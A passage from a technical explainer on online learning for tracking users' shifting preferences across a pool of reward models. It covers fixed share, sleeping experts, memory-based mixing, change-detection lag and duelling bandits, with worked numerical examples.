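| Drift model, moves to neighbours only | 31 | kt | An order and β |
| Fixed share with the best rate | 36.5 | kt | α |
| Five copies of fixed share | 38.2 | 5kt | A range for α |
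| Switching method | 40.6 | kt² | Nothing |
| Learn-α | 40.8 | kt√t | t |
| Slowly falling rate, c = 1 | 45.9 | kt | Nothing |
| Run-length model | 50 | kt² | A distribution of segment lengths |
| Quickly falling rate, c = 1 | 54.5 | kt | Nothing |

These bounds are for the worst case, so a tracker with a higher bound can still have a lower loss on real labels. Moving from tuned fixed share to the quickly falling rate adds only 18 nats to the bound. An expert that gives 80% to a response the user picks 90% of the time loses about 37 nats more than a perfect expert over the same 1,000 comparisons, so improving the experts may reduce loss more than refining the transition rule.

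### Sharing the rate across users

Most users supply far fewer than 1,000 labels. With 50 comparisons and a switching rate of 0.4% per comparison, a user's preferences change 0.2 times on average, and about four in five users never change. No method can learn a rate from one such user, but a thousand of them show about 200 changes in total.

The five-copy grid makes it easy to pool data across users. Each user has separate expert weights under each of the five rates. The developer adds up all users' losses under each rate and uses the totals to weight the rates. Learning a common rate this way adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the total loss across all users. Running the switching method separately for each user could add up to 2.6 nats per user, or about 2,600 in total.

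Users probably don't all change equally often, so a single switching rate may suit few of them well. *A Bayesian multilevel hidden Markov model with Poisson-lognormal emissions* (2024) explains, for hidden Markov models in general, that fitting each person separately is inefficient and that the states may not mean the same thing for different people. A multilevel model instead gives each person their own parameters but assumes these vary around a group average, which keeps a few odd observations from producing an extreme estimate.

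A tracker can do this by estimating how the five rates are distributed among existing users and using that distribution as the starting weights for each new user's grid. If 60% of users fit a rate of 0.003, learning that a new user is of this type adds only ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5 nats, to the tracker's log loss. Learning an unusual rate adds more, but the user's own labels can still override the starting weights.

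Each user should keep their own weights on the experts. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (2026) similarly combines shared and personal parts in a model of viewing habits. It fits one set of transitions for everybody but measures each person's behaviour against their own baseline, so that a heavy viewer's ordinary day isn't mistaken for a change. Users can also share information about which experts are useful. *Online Multitask Learning with Long-Term Memory* (2020) proves a bound for many learners who use the same few experts from a large pool. The group only has to find those few once, and each learner then chooses among them.

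### Choosing a tracker

What a developer knows about the changes settles most of the choice:

1. **If you have an estimate of how often people change, use fixed share.** Convert the estimate to a rate per comparison. Someone who changes every 13 weeks and makes ten comparisons a week has a rate of 1 in 130, or 0.8%. If the estimate is rough, round it down.
2. **If comparisons arrive irregularly, set the rate per day.** With a daily rate of 1%, the share step after a 30-day absence should use 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. The bound still applies, with each gap contributing according to its own rate.
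3. **If you know only a plausible range, use a small grid of rates.** The switching method is the alternative when even the range is unknown and each user's history is short enough for quadratic time.
4. **If users give fewer than a few hundred labels each, take the starting weights for the grid from other users.**
5. **Depart from an even redraw at a constant rate only for a specific reason.** Gradual change along a known scale calls for ordered experts, and bursts call for a run-length model. A falling rate suits a pool in which one model should overtake the others and stay ahead.
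6. **If two or more trackers seem reasonable, run them together.** A Bayesian mixture of four trackers adds at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the loss of whichever turns out best.

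## Experts that apply only part of the time, and preferences that return

The trackers described so far need a prediction from every expert on every comparison. This can cause problems when a reward model fits only one kind of question. A model trained on programmers' choices may favour terse answers with code. If it also has to predict what a user wants to read after a parent's death, it will probably predict badly and lose weight that it should have on the next programming question.

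Freund and colleagues solve this with sleeping experts, which may abstain from predicting on some comparisons. An expert is asleep when it abstains and awake otherwise. Any rule may decide which experts are awake, provided it doesn't use the label.

### Updating only the awake experts

The tracker takes a weighted average of the awake experts' probabilities. It then applies the Bayesian update to those experts' weights and rescales them to add up to the same total as before. The sleeping experts' weights don't change.

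Suppose a user asks about grief and chooses a long, warm answer over a short, practical one. The pool contains a coding expert, which is asleep, and two others:

| Expert | Weight before | Probability given to the warm answer | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | Asleep | 50% |
| Brevity | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Warmth | 20% | 90% | 37.5% |

The tracker gives the warm answer a probability of (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9)/0.5, or 48%. The two awake experts have a combined weight of 50% before and after the update. If the coding expert had been forced to predict and given the warm answer a probability of 10%, its weight would have dropped to 17%.

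The bound follows from the update in a few lines. On each comparison for which an expert is awake, its weight changes by the factor

(expert's probability for the pick) / (tracker's probability for the pick).

The logarithm of this factor is the tracker's loss minus the expert's. The weight starts at 1/k and can't exceed 1, so for every expert

tracker's loss − expert's loss, counted only while the expert is awake ≤ ln k.

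*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to see this, which it credits to Chernov and Vovk. We treat each sleeping expert as having the same loss as the tracker. The ordinary Bayesian update then leaves its weight unchanged, and the old ln k bound still holds.

The guarantee covers each expert only on the comparisons that expert applies to. If no expert applies to a comparison, the tracker has no prediction, so a pool of specialists needs at least one general reward model that applies to every comparison.

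### Topics, user groups and new reward models

Suppose a developer has five topics and four candidate reward models for each. Choosing one candidate per topic gives 4^5, or 1,024, combined reward models. The tracker keeps only 20 weights, and its regret against the best combination is at most 5 ln 4, or about 6.9 nats.

Separate Bayesian mixtures for the five topics would do equally well here. Sleeping experts become more useful when their areas overlap. If we add four general reward models that are always awake, the regret is at most ln 24, or 3.2 nats, against the best general model, and 5 ln(24/5), or 7.8 nats, against the best team of topic models. Five separate mixtures of eight experts each would have a bound of 10.4 nats against either.

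The same approach works for user groups. A service with one tracker for all its users can include one expert that is awake only for beginners and another that is awake only for nurses. Both are awake for a user who belongs to both groups, and the bound holds for each group's comparisons. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (Luo and Schapire, 2015) also allows partial membership. Each expert has a confidence between 0 and 1 on each comparison, and its regret on that comparison is weighted by that confidence.

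Forecasters have used specialists for demand that depends on the season or the day. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, combined forecasting models in this way for Slovakia and France, and report lower average errors and fewer large ones. They also adapted fixed share to sleeping experts, but their version moves all of an expert's weight to the awake experts when it falls asleep. This works badly for tracking preferences, because the coding expert would lose the weight it had built up whenever the user changed the subject. It is better to apply the share step only among the awake experts and keep their combined weight the same. If the topics don't overlap, this amounts to running fixed share separately for each topic, so a user can change their mind about one topic without affecting the others.

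A reward model that joins midway can be treated as a sleeping expert, one that made no predictions until it joined. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) shows that the tracker doesn't need to know in advance how many will join. Every expert gets a starting weight of 1, and the tracker divides by the total weight when predicting. A ninth reward model then enters a pool of eight with a ninth of the weight, and the other eight keep the same weights relative to one another. From then on, the tracker's regret against the ninth model is at most ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

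Treating the newcomer as asleep before its arrival avoids giving it credit for old comparisons that it would have predicted well. If it trained on those comparisons, that credit would reward it for hindsight.

### How sleeping copies produce fixed share

Freund and colleagues also use sleeping experts to track changes. They make many virtual copies of each expert, and each copy is awake for a different stretch of time. A sequence of experts with five segments is then represented by five copies that are awake one after another. In their version, each copy has both a start and an end time, which adds about 2 ln t nats to the bound for every segment.

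Adamskiy and colleagues' simpler version drops the end times, which roughly halves this. For each expert, a new copy wakes at every comparison and stays awake. Each copy starts with a weight of 1/k. By comparison s, the copies already awake have a combined weight of s − 1, because the update preserves their total. The k new copies add a weight of 1, so they hold 1/s of the total, spread evenly over the experts.

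All the awake copies of an expert make the same prediction, so the tracker can add up their weights and store one number per expert. With v_i as expert i's share after the last label, the new weight is

w_i = (1 − 1/s) · v_i + (1/s)/k.

This is fixed share with a switching rate of 1/s, nearly the same as the falling rate in the previous section. If the copies' starting weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − α) per comparison, the rate settles at α instead.

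### Regret on every interval

The copies also give a guarantee for shorter periods. Adaptive regret is the tracker's loss on a given interval minus that of the best expert for that interval. Take the interval from comparison a to comparison b. The copy of the best expert that woke at a had a weight of 1/k, and by b all the awake copies together weigh b. Its weight can't have grown by more than a factor of kb, so

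adaptive regret from a to b ≤ ln(kb).

With eight experts, this is at most 9.0 nats on every interval in the first 1,000 comparisons.

Splitting the sequence into segments, applying the bound to each one and adding the results gives a bound on switching regret. For five segments of 200 comparisons, this is 7.4 + 8.1 + 8.5 + 8.8 + 9.0, or 41.7 nats. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the reverse doesn't always work, because the total can be low even if regret is high on one interval. They also report that no algorithm can guarantee lower regret on all intervals than fixed share with suitable switching rates.

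A bad week matters more to a user than a good yearly average, so adaptive regret is the more relevant guarantee, though it is still weak over short periods. For a user who picks their favourite 90% of the time, a regret of 9 nats could cancel a perfect expert's entire gain over a coin flip on an interval shorter than about 24 comparisons.

These bounds are for log loss. For losses between 0 and 1, where fixed share also has a learning rate to set, *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) notes that the algorithm's bound on a short interval is as loose as on a long one. Luo and Schapire's algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, removes the need for tuning. It keeps two totals for each expert: R, the tracker's loss minus the expert's, and C, the sum of the absolute differences. The expert's weight is proportional to

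e^(max(R + 1, 0)²/(3(C + 1))) − e^(max(R − 1, 0)²/(3(C + 1))).

An expert that is at least one unit of loss behind the tracker gets no weight. To handle changes, AdaNormalHedge also starts a new copy of every expert at each comparison. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the bounds are:

| Algorithm, with nothing known in advance | Regret from a to b | Switching regret, m segments |
|---|---|---|
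| AdaNormalHedge | √(L ln(ka)) | √(mL ln(kt)) |
| Fixed share | √(b ln(kb)) | m√(t ln(kt)) |

L is the loss of the best expert on the interval, or of the best sequence. The bound in the first row is tighter when the best expert makes few mistakes, and it nearly matches what perfectly tuned fixed share achieves. If one expert is better on average by a fixed margin throughout each segment, the square root disappears.

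The missing constants are large, though. If the best of eight experts makes 100 mistakes between comparisons 9,001 and 10,000, Luo and Schapire's full bound still allows about 195 extra mistakes. AdaNormalHedge also handles kt copies at comparison t, although a pruning method reduces this to about k ln t with a somewhat weaker bound. A reward-model tracker that averages probabilities under log loss doesn't need AdaNormalHedge, because the falling switching rate already limits its extra loss to ln(kb) without tuning. The algorithm is for developers who must count mistakes or can follow only one reward model at a time.

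### Preferences that return

A student who wants long answers before exams will probably want them again before exams next term. Fixed share doesn't use this pattern. After a long stretch of short answers, the "long" expert's weight is close to the minimum of α/k, about as low as the weights of experts that have never predicted well.

Bousquet and Warmuth give such experts a memory by changing where the shared weight goes. Instead of spreading it evenly over the pool, their method, mixing past posteriors, spreads it according to the weights the tracker held in the past. In the simplest version, the new weight is

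w_i = (1 − α) · v_i + α · (average of expert i's weight after all earlier updates, including the even starting weights).

The tracker needs to store only the current weights and a running average of past weights. If the "long" expert was in force for half of the past and α is 0.01, its weight restarts from about 0.5%.

How much this helps depends on the size of the pool. In fixed share, every new segment adds ln k to the bound for finding its expert, even if that expert was in force a month ago. With a memory, each distinct expert adds ln k only once. Returning to it means identifying an earlier moment when it had a high weight, and the difficulty of that depends on the length of the history, not on the number of experts. Suppose a user changes ten times in 1,000 comparisons, always between the same two experts. One pool has eight reward models. The other has 59,049, one for each way to want,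 avoid or ignore ten attributes. With the best settings, the bounds in nats are:

| Tracker | 8 experts | 59,049 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 79 | 177 |
| Mixing past posteriors, plain average | 129 | 147 |
| Mixing past posteriors, favouring recent weights | 127 | 145 |
| Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth's bound | 116 | 134 |
| Robinson and Herbster's bound | 111 | 129 |
| Ideal, with far too many weights to compute | 58 | 76 |

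The fourth row comes from *Putting Bayes to sleep*, by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, which explains the method with sleeping experts, or specialists. Each specialist wakes and sleeps many times. The team that matches this user has two specialists, and exactly one is awake at any time. Every change therefore adds to the bound twice, once for the specialist that falls asleep and once for the one that wakes.

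Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, avoid the second charge the first time an expert comes into force. One of their two algorithms keeps a memory u_i for each expert, which starts at 1/k. After each label it updates both numbers, using the old u_i in the first line:

w_i = (1 − α) · v_i + α · u_i

u_i = (1 − θ) · u_i + θ · v_i.

A higher θ makes the memory follow recent weights more closely, and θ = 0 gives fixed share. Robinson and Herbster prove that this is the same algorithm as Koolen and colleagues', so the improvement is in the proof. They suggest choosing α and θ by averaging over several settings.

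For the user in the table, a memory lowers the bound only when the pool has more than about 300 experts. A developer with eight reward models, or 24 monthly snapshots, has little reason to add one. The bounds understate the benefit of memory because they ignore how often an expert was in force, but the actual gain in a small pool is modest too. With eight experts, the "long" expert restarts from 0.5% with a memory and 0.125% under fixed share. If each long pick raises its odds ninefold, the memory saves less than one comparison at each return. With 59,049 experts, the "long" expert restarts from 0.000017% under fixed share, and the memory saves between four and five comparisons.

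Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations used 20,000 experts and settings tuned in hindsight. When three experts took turns over seven segments, fixed share had the same burst of extra loss after every change, while the version with memory had smaller bursts when an earlier expert returned. When ten experts appeared for the first time one after another, fixed share did slightly better, because the version with memory put extra weight on earlier experts before any of them had returned.

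In another test, one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and a second for 50. Fixed share never gave the second expert enough weight to follow it within 50 rounds. With memory, the second expert's weight started higher each time, and after five short segments the tracker could follow it. Memory may help most with preferences that show up briefly but regularly, such as one for quick answers while travelling.

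### What a learning expert should train on

Everything so far takes the experts' predictions as given. If a reward model keeps training on the user's choices, the developer also has to decide which choices to train it on. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, ask whether an expert should learn from all the data or only from the segments in which it is the active expert. Ordinary fixed share works with experts that learn from all the data.

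Their companion paper, *Freezing and Sleeping* (2010), illustrates the problem with an expert that estimates how often an outcome occurs, on data that switch and then switch back. For a preference tracker, suppose a user picks the short answer 90 times in 100 comparisons, then 10 times in 100 during exams, then 90 times in 100 again. The expert predicts a short pick with probability (short picks so far + 1)/(comparisons so far + 2). Its total loss depends on what it learns from:

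| Training data | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| All earlier comparisons | 200 |
| The current segment only | 105 |
| All earlier comparisons with the same preference | 103 |
| For comparison: always predicting 50% | 208 |

The expert trained on all the data does only slightly better than a coin flip. The other figures are based on knowing when the preference changes, so they don't include the regret a tracker would incur.

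The third row requires two copies of the expert, one for each preference, and a decision about what happens to a copy while the other is in force. Koolen and van Erven distinguish two schemes. In freezing, the copy stops and later resumes exactly where it left off, like an e-mail conversation that pauses while other messages arrive. In sleeping, the copy receives no data but its internal clock keeps running, like a television channel that continues while you watch another. (This is a narrower use of the word than Freund and colleagues', whose sleeping experts merely abstain.)

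Freezing and sleeping differ only if the expert models how things change over time. Most reward models don't, so freezing is the natural choice for them. It also suits a student whose exam habits next term resemble last term's. Sleeping suits an expert with a built-in trend. For example, a novice programmer may need less explanation every month, even in months when they ask only about cooking, so a reward model that predicts this trend should continue it during the gap.

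Neither scheme is always better than training every expert on all the data. Koolen and van Erven note that if the data follow a single pattern and the experts learn it at different speeds, each should receive all of it. Much of what a reward model learns, such as a dislike of factual errors, probably stays the same when the response length a user prefers changes, so relearning it in every segment would waste labels. A sensible compromise is to train a shared model on everything and give each recurring preference its own small output layer, which the developer freezes when that preference doesn't apply.

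The tracker isn't given the segment boundaries. For experts that are themselves hidden Markov models, Koolen and van Erven's algorithms handle every possible segmentation at once, with the same form of regret bound as fixed share and often the same running time. A neural network trained by gradient descent doesn't have this structure. The direct alternative is to start a new copy of each expert at every comparison, which produces 1,000 copies of each after 1,000 comparisons. *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) shows how to keep only about ln t copies after t comparisons, with a regret bound that is larger by a factor of ln t. This is practical for small output layers, but it covers only the current segment, not earlier ones with the same preference.

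When preferences may return, a developer can train whichever output layer has the most weight. The fixed-share bound still holds relative to the predictions the layers actually made, but not relative to those of layers trained on perfectly sorted data. This method is most likely to train the wrong layer just after a change, when the old layer still has the most weight and would learn from choices that reflect the new preference. Waiting for ten or so further comparisons before assigning a choice to a layer prevents most of these errors but slows learning.

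## How long a change goes unnoticed

Waiting ten comparisons before assigning a choice to an output layer only works if the tracker detects a change about that quickly. The regret bounds don't show whether it does, because they limit total loss, not delay. The detection lag is the number of comparisons between a change in preference and the moment the tracker favours the right expert. This lag depends on how far ahead the old expert is when the preference changes, and on how much evidence each new comparison provides against it.

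### Calculating the lag

Suppose the pool has two experts. The "short" expert gives the short answer a 70% chance of winning and the "long" expert gives it 30%. A user who used to pick the short answer 70% of the time now picks the long one 70% of the time.

The log-odds, ln(weight of "short" / weight of "long"), measure the old expert's lead. Each long pick lowers them by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats, and each short pick raises them by the same amount. With 70% long picks, they fall by 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85, or 0.34 nats per comparison on average. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new preference and the old expert's predictions:

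D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x)),

where x runs over the possible picks, q(x) is the chance that the user now makes pick x, and p(x) is the chance the old expert gives it. Dividing the lead by the evidence gives a rule of thumb:

lag ≈ log-odds in favour of the old expert / D(q ‖ p).

In a plain Bayesian mixture, the lead keeps growing while the preference is stable. After 500 comparisons it averages 169 nats (0.34 per comparison), and erasing it takes another 500 comparisons. In fixed share with α = 0.01, the "long" expert's weight never drops below α/2, or 0.5%. The lead is therefore at most ln(0.995/0.005), or 5.3 nats, and the lag is about 16 comparisons however long the old preference lasted. With α = 0.1, the maximum lead is 2.9 nats and the lag is about 9 comparisons.

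The rule overestimates the lag for fixed share. Occasional contrary picks keep the "short" expert's lead below its maximum, and the share step keeps passing weight to the "long" expert while it catches up. With both effects included, the lag averages about 12 comparisons with α = 0.01 and 5 with α = 0.1, even if the user picked the short answer many times in a row just before the change.

Stronger preferences are much easier to detect. If the experts predict 90% and 10% and the user's choices match, each comparison provides 1.76 nats of evidence, and the lag with α = 0.01 is about 3 comparisons. A larger pool makes the lag slightly longer because each expert's minimum weight is smaller. For the 70% preference, the rule gives a lag of 20 comparisons with eight experts, instead of 16.

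These figures assume that one expert describes the new preference exactly. If none does, the evidence per comparison is the old expert's average loss minus the new expert's. If the user now picks the long answer only 60% of the time, the average losses of the 70% and 30% experts differ by 0.17 nats, and the rule's lag doubles to 31 comparisons. If the user has become indifferent, the two experts have the same average loss, and neither gains a lasting lead.

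The rule also explains why a long lag may not show up in the regret bound. Sixteen comparisons at 0.34 nats each add up to about 5.3 nats, and so do three comparisons at 1.76. A weak change that goes unnoticed for weeks can therefore add no more regret than a complete reversal that the tracker follows within days.

### Faster detection means more false alarms

A higher switching rate shortens the lag, but it also makes the tracker react to chance. For the 70% and 30% experts:

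| Tracker | Rule-of-thumb lag | More exact average lag | Stable comparisons before it first favours the wrong expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture after 500 comparisons | 500 | 500 | Practically never happens |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 16 | 12 | Over 300 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.1 | 9 | 5 | About 30 |

Even when nothing has changed, the tracker favours the wrong expert more than a tenth of the time with α = 0.1 and about 1% of the time with α = 0.01. The higher rate can also add as much as 0.051 nats of loss per stable comparison, compared with 0.005 for the lower one. A perfect 70% expert gains only 0.082 nats per comparison over a coin flip, so the higher rate could cancel more than half of that.

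Statisticians have studied the same trade-off since the 1950s as change-point detection, which aims to raise an alarm soon after a data source changes without raising too many false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each observation, CUSUM adds ln(probability under the new distribution / probability under the old one) to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold b. The total tends to fall before a change and to rise by D(q ‖ p) per observation afterwards.

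The maximum lead in fixed share works much like CUSUM's threshold, b. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that the detection delay grows in proportion to b, while the average time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b. For the 70% preference, raising b by 1 nat therefore adds about three comparisons to the delay and makes false alarms 2.7 times rarer. This trade-off is usually worthwhile unless the user gives very few comparisons.

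No detector can escape this trade-off. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model starts making things up, explains the limit simply. To average γ observations between false alarms, a detector has to collect about ln γ nats before it stops, so its worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / D(q ‖ p).

For the 70% preference and γ = 1,000, this limit is 20 comparisons. It becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. When false alarms are a few hundred comparisons apart, a good detector can be several comparisons faster than the limit. The hallucination detector's signals provide an estimated 3.5 nats per token, ten times as much as one of these comparisons, so its limit is a tenth as long.

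A developer may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound on the detection deadline in this case. Suppose the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 comparisons must be at most 5%, and the detector must catch a change by the deadline 95% of the time. For the 70% preference, the leading terms of the bound give a minimum deadline of about 17 comparisons.

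The Shiryaev algorithm, a classical change detector, keeps a probability p that the change has already happened. Before each observation it raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ, where ρ is the assumed chance of a change at each step, and then it uses Bayes' rule to update p on the observation. This is fixed share with two experts, except that the sharing step only moves weight from the old expert to the new one. Xie, Zou and colleagues report that the Shiryaev algorithm has the shortest average detection delay for a given probability of false alarm, provided that both distributions are known and a change is equally likely at every step. A preference tracker must also be able to move weight back, because the user may change again.

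### Using fixed share to raise an alarm

A tracker can adapt without an alarm, but a developer may want one as a signal to pause tuning a language model, ask the user a question or start training a new expert.

Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, build an alarm from two forecasters that run side by side. One uses exponential weights, which with log loss is the Bayesian mixture, and the other uses fixed share. The alarm goes off when

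total loss of the mixture − total loss of fixed share

passes a threshold. While nothing changes, the two lose about the same amount. After a change, the mixture stays with the old expert while fixed share moves to a better one, so the difference grows. In the earlier example with three experts and α = 0.05, it is −0.3 nats after ten short picks and 5.3 nats after ten long picks have followed.

This alarm usually comes after the tracker has adapted, because the difference becomes large only once fixed share is predicting better. Fixed share's switching rate, α, should also be low. In a stable period fixed share keeps losing slightly more than the mixture, and it has to make up this deficit before the difference can reach the threshold. With two experts and α = 0.01, the deficit could be as large as 50 nats after 10,000 stable comparisons. In their analysis of what happens after a change,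 Markovich and Puchkin set α to one over the total number of observations, which keeps the deficit to about 1 nat.

They prove that, with high probability, the difference stays small before a change, growing at most with the cube of a logarithm of the stable period's length. They also prove a lower bound on the difference after a change, which rises with the gap between the mixture's predictions and the best new ones. These results don't apply directly to a pool of reward models under log loss, because their detector uses squared-error losses and infinitely many experts.

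One experiment tested the fixed-share detector on a smartphone's motion sensor readings as its owner changed activity seven times. The detector took 15.4 readings on average to detect a change and raised one false alarm. The four alternatives averaged between 16.3 and 25.9 readings, with one or two false alarms each. The delays varied widely, by about ten readings either way for the fixed-share detector, so seven changes are too few to establish that it is faster. The test does show that comparing the two losses can work as an alarm on real data.

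### A planning example

How much of a user's time does the lag take up? The HorizonBench study of Li and colleagues offers a starting point. If one notable event happens every fortnight and 17.5% of events change preferences, a change comes every 2/0.175, or 11.4 weeks. A user who makes five comparisons a week then makes 57 between changes. With α = 0.01, the share of each segment that the tracker spends on the wrong expert is roughly:

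| Strength of the preference | Comparisons per week | Comparisons per segment | Lag | Share of segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, reversing to 10% | 5 | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| 80%, reversing to 20% | 5 | 57 | 6 | 11% |
| 70%, reversing to 30% | 5 | 57 | 16 | 27% |
| 70%, reversing to 30% | 20 | 229 | 16 | 7% |

At five comparisons a week, a lag of 16 comparisons for the 70% preference means that the tracker bases its predictions on the old preference for more than three weeks. Raising α to 0.1 cuts the rule-of-thumb lag to 9 comparisons, or 15% of the segment, but causes more false switches during the rest of the segment. When the more exact lags and the false switches are included, the tracker follows the wrong expert for about a fifth of the segment at either setting. A higher switching rate therefore barely helps here, whereas more comparisons, or comparisons the user feels more strongly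 about, would help a great deal.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- **Events happen once a fortnight.** This was the study's survey schedule, not a measured rate of life events.
- **Changes in ratings carry over to choices.** The study measured only ratings, and some of the 17.5% may be noise.
- **Each change is a sudden, complete reversal.** A preference that weakens or fades gradually takes longer to detect.
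- **One of the two experts is always right.** If the pool lacks an expert for the new preference, the lag has no fixed limit.
- **Every comparison tests the changed preference.** This is the least realistic assumption, because a user who makes five comparisons a week probably makes them on several topics.

The lag matters less when changes are further apart. If notable events happen only every two months, the segment lasts nearly a year, and the same 16 comparisons take up about 6% of it.

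### Comparisons that provide no evidence

If two experts assign the same probability to a pick, the update multiplies both weights by the same number, so their relative weight doesn't change. A comparison between two short answers therefore provides no evidence about whether the user now prefers long ones.

Unnoticed changes are a serious problem when the system also chooses which answers to show. Suppose it learns that a user likes short answers and then offers only short ones. If the user starts to prefer long answers, no comparison can reveal it, because the user still has to choose between two short answers. The tracker may predict those choices as well as before, in which case its loss won't rise.

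Under fixed share, the leading expert does lose weight in such a period. If α = 0.01 and the "short" expert starts with 99.5% of the weight, that drops to about 68% after 100 uninformative comparisons. This is reasonable, since the preference may have changed in the meantime. But the weights only approach equality, so the "long" expert never takes the lead without evidence.

An occasional informative comparison is enough to detect the change eventually. Suppose one comparison in five offers a long answer against a short one. The share step still runs on the other four, which raises the "long" expert's minimum weight by the time each informative comparison arrives. The rule then gives a lag of about 11 informative comparisons instead of 16. At five comparisons a week, however, that is 11 weeks, about as long as the preference lasts in the planning example. If the user picked the preferred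 length 90% of the time, and the experts predicted this, two or three informative comparisons would be enough.

The choice of comparisons therefore affects how long a change goes unnoticed. In *Learning Where to Look*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) study a detector that can watch only one of several data streams at a time. Any of the streams may change, and some changes are easier to see than others. They argue that a policy learned during a stable period can't be relied on to detect changes quickly, so the detector must be forced to explore. The usual approach is to check the streams in turn, which wastes observations if only a few streams reveal the change.

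Huang and colleagues' method treats each observation's evidence for a change as a reward. It chooses which stream to observe by average evidence, plus a bonus for streams it has rarely observed. It discards these averages at regular intervals and starts again, because otherwise it would mostly keep observing the stream that looked most informative before the change. Huang and colleagues prove that, as false alarms become rare, the delay approaches ln γ divided by the evidence from the most informative stream that changed. This is the best possible delay, even if that stream were known in advance.

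In a preference tracker, the streams could be types of comparison, such as short against long or warm against formal. If there are five types and only length preferences have changed, taking the types in turn provides a fifth as much evidence per comparison as asking only about length. A developer can usually predict which pairs would be informative by checking where the experts disagree most. Huang and colleagues' main method assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, and a pool of calibrated experts would roughly supply them.

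### Duelling bandits

Exploration means that a user who still prefers short answers has to read some long ones. Duelling bandits are a mathematical model of this problem. In each of T rounds, the system picks two of K options, the user chooses between them, and the system learns only which one won. The options might be K styles of answer. The system gets no feedback on options it doesn't show, whereas every expert in a pool receives a loss on every label.

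Most of the theory assumes that one option, called the Condorcet winner, would beat or at least tie with every other option in a direct comparison. Let P_t(a, b) be the chance that the user prefers a to b in round t. If the current winner is a* and the system shows options a and b, it incurs

½ · [(P_t(a*, a) − ½) + (P_t(a*, b) − ½)].

Adding this up over all rounds gives the dynamic regret, which compares the system's choices with the best choice in each round. A round adds nothing if the system shows the winner twice, and at most 0.5 otherwise. But showing the winner twice yields no information, so the system can't detect changes without incurring some regret.

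Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, adapt the idea behind fixed share to this setting. Their algorithm, DEX3.S, has two players, each of which chooses one option using its own set of weights. Each player sometimes picks at random so that every option keeps appearing. When an option wins, the player divides the reward by the probability of having chosen it, to correct for how rarely it appears, so a win by an option chosen 5% of the time counts 20 times as much. The player then adds a small fraction of the total weight to every option, much like the share step.

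If preferences switch S times and the algorithm knows S, its dynamic regret is of order √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. If the algorithm doesn't know S, their bound is S√(KT). For preferences that move continuously, they measure the total change by V, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any P_t(a, b). If the algorithm knows V, its regret is of order V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is again the best possible.

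With ten styles, 10,000 rounds and five switches, √(SKT) is 707, or 0.07 per round. For one user who makes 50 comparisons and switches once, it is 22, while the worst possible regret is 25. The guarantee is therefore almost meaningless for most individual users and becomes useful only over thousands of rounds. In Saha and Gupta's simulations, DEX3.S only slightly outperformed two algorithms designed for a fixed benchmark, even over long runs. The gap may be small because random exploration already helps those algorithms recover after a change.

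### Adapting to an unknown number of changes

Counting every change in preference can greatly overstate how often the system needs to react. If a user keeps changing their mind about which of two disliked styles is worse, the best style stays the same and the system has no reason to react. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, count only changes of the Condorcet winner. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the number of changes in advance, and its regret is of order K√(ST), where S is now the number of changes of winner.

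ANACONDA runs in episodes. It starts each one with all the options and compares random pairs, eliminating an option once another has beaten it by more than chance could plausibly explain. Because an eliminated option might later become the user's favourite unnoticed, the algorithm brings back all the options in replays scheduled at random times. Long replays are rarer than short ones, and all replays become rarer as the episode goes on. For example, 400 rounds into an episode, the chance of starting a 16-round replay is 1 in 80 per round. If the replays show that the remaining options have been doing badly too, the algorithm eliminates them and starts a new episode.

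The replays limit the regret that exploration adds, but they also make the algorithm slower to notice a change after a long stable period. This tradeoff is sensible for keeping total regret low, but a user whose preferences change after a stable year may wait a long time for the algorithm to notice.

### Which changes can be tracked

Some changes of winner hardly matter, for instance when the new favourite is barely better than the old one or the change soon reverses. Researchers therefore also count significant shifts. An option has significant regret over n rounds if its total disadvantage against each round's winner is at least √(Kn). A significant shift has happened once every option has had significant regret at some point since the last shift. Until then, at least one option is safe to keep showing because it has not had significant regret.

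An ideal algorithm would have a regret of order √(KLT), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, prove that whether this is possible depends on how the preferences fit together. Two conditions matter. Both assume that the options have an order in each round, and both concern any three options with a ranked above b and b above c:

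- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** a's margin over c is at least as large as a's margin over b and b's margin over c.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** a's margin over c is no larger than those two margins added together.

With both conditions, tracking is possible. Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm with a regret of order √(KLT) that doesn't need to know L.

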